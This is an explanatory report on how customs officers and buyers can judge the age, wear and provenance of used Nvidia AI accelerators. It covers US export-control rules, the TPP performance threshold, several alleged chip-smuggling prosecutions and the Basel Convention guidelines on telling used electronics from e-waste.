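# Verifying the age and provenance of used AI accelerators for resale and export controls

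## What age, service life and provenance mean for a used AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia dominates the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs), including the A100, the H100 and the newer B300, which data centres usually buy in servers of eight. Operators often sell their old servers when they retire or re-equip a site, and these sales supply a second-hand market. The United States restricts who may have many of the same models, so some are also smuggled. Anyone trying to distinguish second-hand sales from smuggling has to ask how old a chip is, how much use is left in it and who has had it.

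Suppose a customs officer opens a container and finds a pallet of eight-GPU servers. The shipper's paperwork lists them as retired data-centre stock, but the stickers with their model and serial numbers are missing or too scratched to read.

The story could easily be true, since used chips are openly traded. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, and requests had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). But the story could also be false, since sellers in China commonly erase GPU serial numbers to escape detection, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in TechRadar's *Report claims renting slower Nvidia AI GPUs is cheaper in China*. If the advertisements are honest, the potential profit is large. A B300 server costs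 about $550,000 in the United States, while traders in China have quoted about $3 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The New York Post found those listings but could not verify them, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

Even when a chip is truthfully described as "retired", the officer can infer little about its wear. In November 2026 a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and within weeks brokers were discussing deals for thousands of B300s. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, which draws on CNBC's reporting, attributes the sudden supply to the rule. The owners were selling because they had lost their intended customers, so some of the chips may hardly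 have been used.

### Four properties that come apart

Manufacturing age is the time since the factory made the chip. Operating age is the total time the chip has spent powered and working. Remaining service life is how much longer an owner can expect the chip to work, or to be worth running. Provenance is the record of who made, bought, held and moved that particular chip.

Two H100s that left the factory in the same week of December 2024 have the same manufacturing age, but their operating ages can differ. If one ran around the clock until December 2026 while the other stayed packaged in a warehouse, the first would have an operating age of about 17,500 hours and the second would have an operating age of zero. A buyer couldn't learn this difference from the production date, and the warehouse chip would look new even on a perfect test of wear.

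Remaining service life is more complicated because it is both physical and economic. The warehouse chip should physically outlast the other. But if newer chips make an H100 not worth the electricity to run it, both chips reach that point at the same time, and the warehouse chip has spent two years of its economic life in storage. An old, worn chip can also still be worth money. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* described strong demand in 2025 for rebuilt A100s, a model that Nvidia launched in 2020. Buyers wanted them for inference (running a finished model, which takes less computing than training one) and were paying for refurbished boards even as reliability declined.

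Provenance, unlike the other three, is not a physical property. If a smuggler had once owned the warehouse chip, its silicon would be no different. Resale firms therefore ask about a chip's history as well as its hardware. In *Sell Your Used NVIDIA GPUs For Top Dollar*, the used-equipment dealer exIT Technologies asks sellers for serial and part numbers, photographs and locations. It also asks whether the GPUs came from a data centre or a test lab, whether they mined cryptocurrency and what repairs they have had, though most of this information rests on the seller's word.

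The two ages leave better evidence. A chip's model limits how old it can be. Del Sozzo's (2026) survey of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs dates the A100 to 2020, the H100 to 2022 and the B300 to 2025, so a B300 on sale in December 2026 cannot be five years old. Some servers can also report when a GPU was made. Nvidia's (2023) guide to finding serial numbers includes a sample reply from a server's management controller, a small computer that monitors the machine. The reply lists separate production dates for the GPU and the board that holds it.

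The nearest thing to an odometer for operating age is a field named "Time Run" in Nvidia's management software. Nvidia's manual defines it as a stored, cumulative count of the lifetime of the GPU's driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip. Driver time is only a rough measure of work done because, in one common setting, the driver stays loaded while the GPU is idle. A chip that sat idle for a year could therefore show a similar total to one that spent the year training models.

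### Where the identifying marks sit

Identifying marks are the labels, printed serial numbers and engravings on a box, server, board or chip package. Working inwards from the outside of the pallet:

- The shipping box usually has a label with a model name and serial numbers. Nothing ties it to the contents, and anyone can throw the box away.

- The server chassis has its manufacturer's own label and serial number, which come off without any effect on the chips. Other parts inside may still be legible. Network cards, for instance, have their own labels with a serial number and a network address, as NVIDIA's *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card* explains.

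- The board is where Nvidia puts the GPU's printed serial number, on a sticker with a bar code whose position varies by model. In an eight-GPU server the large baseboard underneath has a serial number too. A sticker peels off and leaves the chip unharmed.

- The chip package, the housing around the silicon, may have markings on its surface, often out of sight under a heat sink. An engraving does not peel, and scraping at it puts the part at some risk, but the chip does not need the engraving in order to run.

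- The electronic identity is a number or cryptographic key stored in the hardware, which software reads once the machine has power. Taking off labels does not touch it.

A seller can remove every mark that an officer can see with the lid closed, without harming the goods. The electronic identity can partly make up for this, since the serial number that the software reports is meant to match the one printed on the board.

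The officer can use a serial number to trace a chip's provenance only if somebody kept a record under that number and lets the officer see it. A legible label also proves little by itself, because people can put a false one on a real machine.

A missing label is weaker evidence of smuggling than it might seem, because labels wear off and refurbishers replace parts. It is a good reason to switch the server on and ask for the sales documents, but it does not show where the server came from.

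### Export, reexport, in-country transfer and diversion

US export law still applies to a chip after it has left the country, and it uses a separate term for each kind of move. An export takes the item out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defines a reexport in *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, according to the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.16* (2016), is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so it can happen without the server being moved.

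In an October 2026 advertisement, a Chinese reseller offered 80 servers, each with eight B300s, which it said were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reported the offer, citing an analysis by the research firm WireScreen, which could not confirm that any of the reseller's shipments had contained restricted Nvidia chips. If the servers exist and first came from the United States, shipping them to Malaysia was an export. Selling them to another company in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer. Sending them to Russia through Hong Kong would be a reexport to Russia, because the regulation treats goods that only pass through a country as going to their final destination.

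A change of use is easier to miss because no sale takes place. A cloud company may hold its chips lawfully and later begin using them to train AI models for a different kind of client. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that this can require a licence, for example when the company knows that its clients are headquartered in China and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

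Diversion means moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its licence or the law does not allow. Any of the three moves can be lawful or diversion, depending largely on the date. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send covered chips to Malaysia and four other countries, or to transfer them within those countries, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies that meet certain conditions. An unlicensed sale of the same servers between two Malaysian warehouses could therefore be lawful the week before the rule took effect and diversion the week after.

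An earlier diversion can also create legal problems for a later, honest sale. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that the controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity" and that a GPU may carry the "taint" of an earlier violation into later use and transfers. In its example, a data-centre operator breaks the rules by knowingly buying GPUs that were exported without the right licence, even if they were already abroad. A careful buyer of third-hand servers therefore wants provenance back to the first sale, not just an invoice from the last owner.

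### Total processing performance

The main test of whether a chip is powerful enough to control is its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS set out the formula in a rule printed in the US government's official gazette, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Industry datasheets count each of these steps as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

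For the H100 there is one trap. The specifications published by Nvidia for the server version of the chip give 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk means "with sparsity", as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster explains, and the figure without sparsity is half as large. Sparsity is a shortcut for tables of numbers that contain zeros in a regular pattern, and it doubles the chip's nominal speed. The BIS formula leaves it out. That gives 1,979 trillion operations per second, and

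TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures lead to the same place: half the speed, twice the bit length. Someone who overlooked the asterisk would get 31,664.

The 2023 rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has 3.3 times that. It also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Del Sozzo found that none of the Nvidia data-centre GPUs released before 2019 fell under the 2022 or 2025 versions of the controls, while most of those from 2020 onwards did. The A100, now the staple of the cheap end of the used market, was among the first models controlled.

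The TPP formula has no term for age or wear. It uses the theoretical peak, which under the rule is the highest rate the manufacturer claims, so an H100 that has run hot for four years has the same TPP as an unused one. A seller therefore cannot argue that wear has brought a chip below the threshold. The officer can work out the TPP from the model alone, without a serial number, a production date or any measure of use.

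### Waste, and permission to buy

A pallet of used servers raises two separate legal questions. The first is whether the servers are waste. Whether second-hand electrical and electronic equipment is legally waste depends mainly on whether it works and whether someone is really going to use it again. The second question is whether this buyer may have these chips in this place, which depends on the chip model, the destination, the user and the intended use.

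Operating age and remaining service life matter for resale but hardly at all for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on diversion lists eleven warning signs for sellers, such as a customer with almost no online presence, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the servers. All eleven concern the customer, the address or the facility, rather than the age or condition of the chip.

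Whether a shipment is waste does not determine whether its sale is legal. Working B300s being shipped to a prohibited buyer are not waste, but the sale is still illegal. A load of burnt-out boards may be waste even if the firm receiving it could lawfully have bought the same boards new. If the officer plugs in one of the unlabelled servers and all eight GPUs pass their tests, she has learned a lot about whether it is waste. She also knows the GPU model, but she still needs to find out who is buying to judge whether the sale is legal.

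## Two smuggling prosecutions: false labels on real chips, real labels on dummy servers

Two large American prosecutions over smuggled Nvidia chips involve labels used in opposite ways. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, warehouse workers allegedly put an invented brand name on genuine chips so they could be exported as ordinary computer parts. The other case, which prosecutors made public in March 2026, is against three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Serial-number stickers were allegedly put on imitation servers so that inspectors would think the real ones were still in a warehouse in Southeast Asia. One man in each case has pleaded guilty. The other defendants who have appeared in court deny the charges, and much of the prosecutors' account is still allegation.

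### Operation Gatekeeper

On 10 October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers, and Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The US attorney in Houston said Hao Global was a shell company with virtually no assets, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster.

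The chips came from Lenovo, a computer maker that also supplies Nvidia hardware for data centres. The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the orders from court documents. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, each holding up to eight H100s, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, though the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The next month a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

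Nothing in that account suggests that anyone changed the labels on the first shipment. Hsu had lied to the seller about the customer, which apparently made relabeling unnecessary.

In January 2025 Hsu paid a deposit on a second order, worth $55.6 million, for 300 more baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user, but the money came from Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta in February. Its shipping information was incorrect and misclassified the goods, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. The agents caught this shipment through its paperwork, and the group used false labels only later, when it moved its operation to warehouses around New York.

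Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer with a small IT company in New York, allegedly ran the relabelling through a Chinese-language group chat of 20 to 30 people. According to The Wire China, he told workers which warehouse to go to and had them cover Nvidia's bar codes and labels with stickers that read "SANDKYAN". The Justice Department calls SANDKYAN a fake company and says in its summary that the workers removed Nvidia's labels instead of covering them. The difference matters because an inspector can peel off a sticker to read the serial number beneath it, but cannot read a label that has been thrown away. Investigators found five such shipments and say the goods went to Canada declared as "adapters", then probably on to China.

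A customs officer who opened one of these boxes would have found a circuit board with an unfamiliar brand on it and papers describing generic parts. The label and the papers agreed, so if she had compared only those two, she would have let the box through. Inspecting the board itself would have been more useful, because a baseboard for eight GPUs is large, heavy and distinctive even with a new label.

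The smugglers' own customers wanted to inspect the chips. In early May 2025, BIS agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse, and an undercover agent visited two days later. CyberScoop reports that the agent saw employees putting SANDKYAN labels on Nvidia GPUs, and that one employee said Gong sent instructions by encrypted chat and the workers were paid in cash. Agents then quietly removed the GPUs. The group thought thieves had stolen them, and a person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom, provided a team could inspect the chips first.

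The team came on 27 May. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised it. According to The Wire China, agents watched on surveillance cameras as the visitors opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels. The visitors were satisfied, and the ransom arrived soon afterwards. The next day three lorries came for the goods, and the agents intervened.

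People who knew the product and had pictures of it could therefore identify it despite the false brand, without laboratory equipment. But no officer seems to have caught a relabelled box that way at a border. A misdescribed shipment and a tip exposed the scheme, and the chat messages and bank transfers then linked people to it.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control statute. Both pleaded not guilty, and in 2026 The Wire China reported that they faced a jury trial in Houston. Lenovo told the magazine that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part.

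On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. A later change in the rules does not excuse earlier smuggling, as Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop. Because the rules can change, an inspector needs to record a date with the model, even when the model is correctly identified.

### The Supermicro-related indictment

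The March 2026 indictment names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, servers worth at least about $510 million went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The indictment does not name the Southeast Asian company, but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, based in Bangkok.

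Many of the servers started in the United States, passed through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and reached the buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. A customs officer on that last leg would have seen a pallet much like the unlabeled one with a plausible story.

The conspirators' harder problem was that Supermicro's own staff wanted to see the servers, which had already left the warehouse. As the orders grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

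The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical replicas, for the audits. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real machines were in China by then. One auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer.

Some of the same dummies were reused in December, when the Commerce Department planned a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer says they are. On 18 December a surveillance camera in the warehouse recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummies, loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, putting them on the boxes and the dummies, and repacking everything in Supermicro's boxes. During the visit Sun allegedly pretended to be an assistant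 at the buyer's law firm and answered questions. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not report what the inspector concluded.

Its account also does not make clear where the stickers came from. Engadget and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* both describe them as belonging to the real servers. If so, someone must have kept the stickers, because the servers were already gone.

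Genuine stickers make this a much better deception than an invented brand. If an inspector checked the machines against a list of the serial numbers that Supermicro sold to the Bangkok company, every number would be real and on the list, and the list would name the right buyer. A similar list would have helped her with the SANDKYAN boxes, if she could still find an Nvidia serial number under the stickers, because it would have led back to a sale that had nothing to do with adapters for Canada.

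What the dummies could not do was run. If all 2,107 machines in the August count were replicas, switching on any one of them would have settled the matter. Nor would mixing in some real servers have helped the hosts much. If only one machine in ten were a dummy, the chance of missing every dummy in a random sample of 22 would be

0.9²² ≈ 0.10

so the inspector would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. She would have to choose the machines herself, though, and the warehouse would need enough power to start them.

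She could also have asked where the servers would run. Officials say OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres, Engadget reports. Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign. Its spokesperson said that a startup's plans for growth in a friendly country are an opportunity for America, and that servers help such firms raise money and find data-centre space. A new company may well order servers before its building is ready, but that is a poor explanation for repacking them and sending them away.

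Much of the evidence that prosecutors have described comes from messages on encrypted apps, in which the conspirators discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep the compliance team from finding out. Neither these messages nor the video, which shows the labels being moved, depended on anyone examining a chip.

### Where the case stands, and Supermicro's reply

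Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts of conspiracy, for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, while Chang is still at large in Taiwan, EconoTimes reports. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

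Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company had itself been deceived and that the alleged conduct violated its policies and controls, according to Nonpro Archive. The company has cut ties with all three men. In August 2026, after an independent review, it said its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November that it was also investigating and that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that the company said in response that it had been responsive.

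A shareholders' lawsuit against Supermicro cites a former employee who says that an executive emailed to ask that Nvidia release chips whose serial numbers had links to the diverted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders*. Supermicro denies that the executive managed its relationship with Nvidia or decided which customers received GPUs, and says that she left voluntarily. The claim rests for now on one person's account, but if such emails exist, somebody had already matched serial numbers to diverted chips.

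### Copied serial numbers

An earlier news report described a trick similar to the dummy servers. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check on their customers in Southeast Asia. The site said some smugglers had passed inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attaching the copies to other servers.

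Copying a number, unlike transferring a sticker, leaves two machines carrying it. If inspectors in Malaysia and Shenzhen compare notes and find the same number, they know that at least one of the machines is false. An inspector at a single site cannot detect this.

Copying also makes the power test more demanding. A replica won't turn on, but the "other servers" may be working machines, perhaps older or less powerful ones, that start normally. The inspector then has to compare the serial numbers that the software reports with those on the stickers.

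### The $300 million arrest

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. He is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The servers contained A100s and H100s. Prosecutors say that Lui and others told American manufacturers that the customers were in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time, and then used freight forwarders to send the servers on to China. These are allegations in an indictment, and court records listed no lawyer for Lui when the news broke.

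An inspector could have learned little from the goods in one order. Lui bought 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

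The reports of the indictment mention no false brand, moved sticker or imitation server. If that is the whole story, an officer in Los Angeles would have seen real servers with their own labels, going to the country named in the papers. The false claim was about who would end up with them. The evidence against Lui is therefore purchase orders, emails and bank records, including records of more than $176 million that Earthmade received in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia.

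Ordinary checks would have fared very differently against the three schemes, judging by what prosecutors describe:

| Check | Gatekeeper: false brand | Supermicro-related case: dummies | Earthmade: false customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the labels with the papers | Misses it, since both describe generic goods | Misses it, since the serial numbers match | Misses it |
| Look up serial numbers in the maker's sales records | Catches it, if a number is still legible | Misses it, since the numbers belong to the buyer | Misses it |
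| Open the box and look at the hardware | Catches it | May miss it, since the dummies were replicas | Misses it |
| Switch the machine on and read its electronic identity | Catches it, though a bare baseboard needs a server to run in | Catches it | Misses it |
| Investigate the buyer and the money | Catches it, since the buyer was a shell company | Catches it, if the inspector looks behind the leases | May catch it, since shipping companies were paying |

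Switching the machine on exposes both kinds of false marking, but it doesn't reveal whether a real server is going to a false customer. Catching that requires looking into the buyer or, as some in Congress propose, checking the chip's location later. Looking into the buyer can be easy. In a Florida case, the buyer on paper was a firm named Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes.

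### The age of the diverted goods

The goods in these cases were new or nearly new. Hsu ordered his first baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024, and they were on their way abroad in November. The Supermicro servers were ordered from the manufacturer and contained H100s, H200s and B200s, which had only recently gone on sale. Lui's A100s were an older model, but he too allegedly ordered servers from American manufacturers. In a related case in Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with the still newer B300 entered China.

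The court papers give dates for the sales but not for the chips' manufacture, so the chips' exact ages are unknown. Apart from factory testing, they would have had almost no operating time. A very low "Time Run" figure would cast doubt on a smuggler's claim that the goods were retired data-centre stock, though it would be far from conclusive. These smugglers do not seem to have made that claim. They said that the goods were adapters, or that the servers were for customers in Southeast Asia.

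Smugglers may also deal in used chips, which are harder to trace. Prosecutors can build a case around a new server because its manufacturer has a purchase order, a named customer and a compliance file. A chip on its third owner has far fewer records. The Gatekeeper case involved about 7,000 chips, while US officials now think that more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors have reached China, according to Engadget. The prosecuted cases may well be a skewed sample of the trade.

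Nvidia's main reply to these cases, as it told The Wire China, is that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. After Lui's arrest it called smuggling "a losing proposition", in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The argument is about remaining service life. A diverted server wears no faster than a lawful one, but its owner can't get official repairs when it breaks. It is doubtful that this deters buyers much, since those in the Supermicro-related case allegedly took half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks.

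Nvidia has also said that its export controls cover second-hand sales. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia (2025) reports that Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo, responding to the Florida case, said the company tracks GPU transactions, including sales of older models on secondary markets. Such records could help an officer with an unlabelled pallet if the chips' earlier owners had reported their sales.

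## The Basel Convention guidelines on telling used equipment from waste

An officer who cannot trace the owners of an unlabelled pallet can still ask whether the servers on it are waste. The international rules for this come from the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty that controls shipments of hazardous and certain other wastes between countries. Since 2008 its member governments, known as parties, have been working on guidelines for telling used electronics from electronic waste (e-waste). They considered making age part of the test but left that choice to each country.

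### Why exporters call waste second-hand

The Convention defines wastes as objects that people dispose of, intend to dispose of, or must dispose of under national law. Disposal includes recycling, so even a working H100 is waste if it is being sent to a metal recycler, while a broken one may not be waste if it is being sent for repair. Identical servers can therefore differ in status because their owners have different plans for them, and testing the chips cannot reveal those plans. Age alone can make a server waste only under the last part of the definition, where national law treats old equipment as waste.

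Waste is much harder to ship than used goods because the Basel Convention requires prior written consent from the importing country and, in some cases, from transit countries. Since 1 January 2025 this consent procedure has covered all e-waste, hazardous or not, according to the Convention's questions and answers on its e-waste amendments. Exporters could previously ship some scrap circuit boards without consent by showing that they were not hazardous. The amendments removed that exemption, so an exporter who wants to avoid the procedure must now argue that the goods are not waste.

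Exporting junk can also be cheaper than dealing with it at home. The Basel Convention's *Technical guidelines on transboundary movements of electrical and electronic waste* (2018), a draft that shows how negotiators changed the text, describes how exporters send equipment to developing countries "ostensibly for reuse", though much of it is unusable or unsaleable and the receiving country has to dispose of it. This is the reverse of the Gatekeeper case, in which smugglers allegedly passed off expensive chips as ordinary parts.

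### Signs of waste

The guidelines are not legally binding. According to the Basel Convention's decision, governments first adopted them in 2015 on the understanding that national law prevails over them. Governments adopted new versions in 2019 and 2023, each "on an interim basis". The 2023 version, from decision BC-16/5, is still in use. According to the Basel Convention (2023), the changes in that version were meant to reflect the e-waste amendments, so the test for telling used equipment from waste is probably close to the one in the 2018 draft.

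Paragraph 30 of that draft lists ten signs that used equipment should normally count as waste. Five concern the goods themselves:

- essential parts are missing;
- a defect affects how the equipment works, and it fails its tests;
- physical damage makes it unsafe or impairs its function, and repair would cost too much;
- it looks so worn that it is harder to sell;
- it contains hazardous parts or substances that the law bans or requires someone to dispose of.

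Another sign that equipment is waste is poor protection against damage in transit. The other four signs are commercial: the equipment has no regular market, it is priced well below working used equipment, the buyer wants to strip it for spare parts, and it is bound for recycling or an uncertain fate.

The officer can judge the packing and scratches immediately, but she has to run the servers to find a dead GPU. Even then, an eight-GPU server with one dead GPU is hard to classify. The Basel Convention draft calls equipment "fully functional" if tests show that it can perform the key functions it was designed for, but it has no rule for this kind of partial failure. The seven working GPUs can still train a model, though more slowly than the buyer of an eight-GPU server expects.

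A bare baseboard is easier to classify because the draft treats a removable component that can be tested separately as equipment in its own right. The baseboard is therefore not incomplete just because it has no server around it. But if a buyer wants whole servers only to strip out the GPUs, that is a sign that the servers are waste, even if they work. A dealer could avoid this by removing the GPUs before export and shipping them as tested components.

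A suspiciously low price may indicate that a load is scrap, but checking for one would not expose smuggling, because traders in China have quoted more than five times the American price for a B300 server. New, well-packaged servers with eager buyers would show hardly any of the ten signs of waste.

### Evidence that equipment is not waste

Paragraph 31 gives an exporter two ways to show that a shipment is not waste, one for equipment that is ready to use and the other for equipment going to a workshop for repair, refurbishment or failure analysis, in which the manufacturer or its agent finds out why something broke.

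| Evidence | Ready for direct reuse | Going to a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Tested and fully functional | May be broken or untested |
| Commercial papers | Invoice and contract, plus the future user or, failing that, the retailer or distributor | Contract with the workshop |
| Test results | A record for every item | No test before shipping, but the workshop reports back on its work |
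| Legal status | Signed declaration that no country of export, import or transit treats the goods as waste | The same |
| Packing | Protection for each piece | The same |
| Hazardous leftovers | No separate condition | The contract makes someone responsible for them |

For direct reuse, a qualified or trained technician should test the equipment before it leaves the exporting country. A visual inspection is unlikely to be enough, but testing the key functions is sufficient for most equipment. The draft refers exporters to sample tests for phones, televisions, washing machines and general computing equipment. A dealer in AI servers would have to choose a more suitable test, such as running all eight GPUs under load.

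The exporter then attaches the test record to the equipment or its packaging "securely but not permanently", where an inspector can read it without unpacking. Unless the record also carries a number that the inspector can check against the machine, someone could move it from a good server to a bad one, much as the defendants in the Supermicro-related case allegedly moved stickers.

If the required papers and proper packing are missing, the officer should treat the goods as potentially hazardous e-waste. She should also presume that the export is illegal unless the countries concerned have consented to a waste shipment. This is the most useful part of the guidelines for the unlabelled pallet, because the exporter, not the officer, has to prove whether the servers work. She can stop them without knowing their age or past owners.

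The remedy is less useful against smuggling. If the exporter is at fault, the exporting country must normally make sure the exporter takes the goods back, usually within 30 days of learning of the case. If nobody has recognised that the servers were being diverted, this could return them to the person trying to divert them.

### Number and year, "if available"

Paragraph 32 lists the information that accompanies the goods, including the sender and receiver, the countries involved, a description and the quantity. The exporter also gives the producer's name, an identification number and the year of production, each only "if available". Details of earlier repairs are optional.

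Even when a form gives an identification number, the number may not identify a particular machine. The Basel Convention draft explains this entry on the recommended forms as "type No.", which suggests a model number rather than a serial number. Forty servers of one type could share a single line, with the quantity given as 40 and the year left blank. An officer could use that line to check that the boxes contained the right product, but not that they contained the 40 servers a particular data centre had retired.

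The warranty entry may be more useful. The exporter has to state whether the equipment is under warranty and, if so, for how long, with no exception for missing information. An officer who knows the manufacturer's usual terms could use this to estimate the date of sale. She could also ask the manufacturer to confirm the warranty, which would probably require a serial number. She would learn much less if the warranty had expired.

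The person who arranges the transport should keep these papers for a year from the start of the shipment. Someone buying the servers from their third owner two years later might find that nobody still has the papers.

### How age became a national matter

The parties mandated work on the guidelines in June 2008, and a first draft followed in September 2010, according to Sims Lifecycle Services, an electronics recycler. When governments adopted the 2015 version, they put age and residual lifetime (remaining service life) in an appendix of unresolved issues.

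The appendix contains three proposals in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. One would have classified equipment as waste once a third or less of its normal life remained. Another would have allowed shipments for repair only if more than a third remained. The last would have required a production date for every piece of equipment except spare parts and components, so GPUs shipped on their own might have been exempt.

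The one-third rule looks precise. If L is the normal life of a type of equipment and a is the age of a particular piece, and if the time left is simply L − a, the equipment becomes waste when

L − a ≤ L/3, or a ≥ 2L/3

Suppose a factory made an A100 server in December 2021. If such servers normally last six years, the cut-off is four years and this one became waste in December 2025. If they normally last nine years, it stays a product until December 2027. Even an officer who knows the exact production date can't tell whether the server is waste without knowing L.

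The appendix does not name the countries behind these proposals, and the American comments on them refer only to "some Parties". The Americans say those parties made the proposals because they think old equipment, or equipment near the end of its life, is unlikely to find a market. This fits the wider complaint about exports that importing countries end up throwing away. The Basel Convention's *Development of Technical Guidelines on e-waste* lists comments on the unresolved issues from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Colombia, the EU, India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway and the State of Palestine, as well as from industry and environmental groups. A government that commented did not necessarily want an age test, because the issues also included old screen technology, medical devices and waste from repairs.

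At a meeting in Nairobi in June 2016, delegates discussed how hard it was to set common criteria for residual lifetime and age, and compromised by agreeing that countries should use their own, according to IISD (2016), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The expert group wrote this into paragraph 27bis of the 2018 draft, which allows a country to add its own test of age or residual lifetime if it respects its other legal obligations. In their decision adopting the 2019 version, governments named the conditions for direct reuse and repair as needing more work, as the Basel Convention records, but did not mention age.

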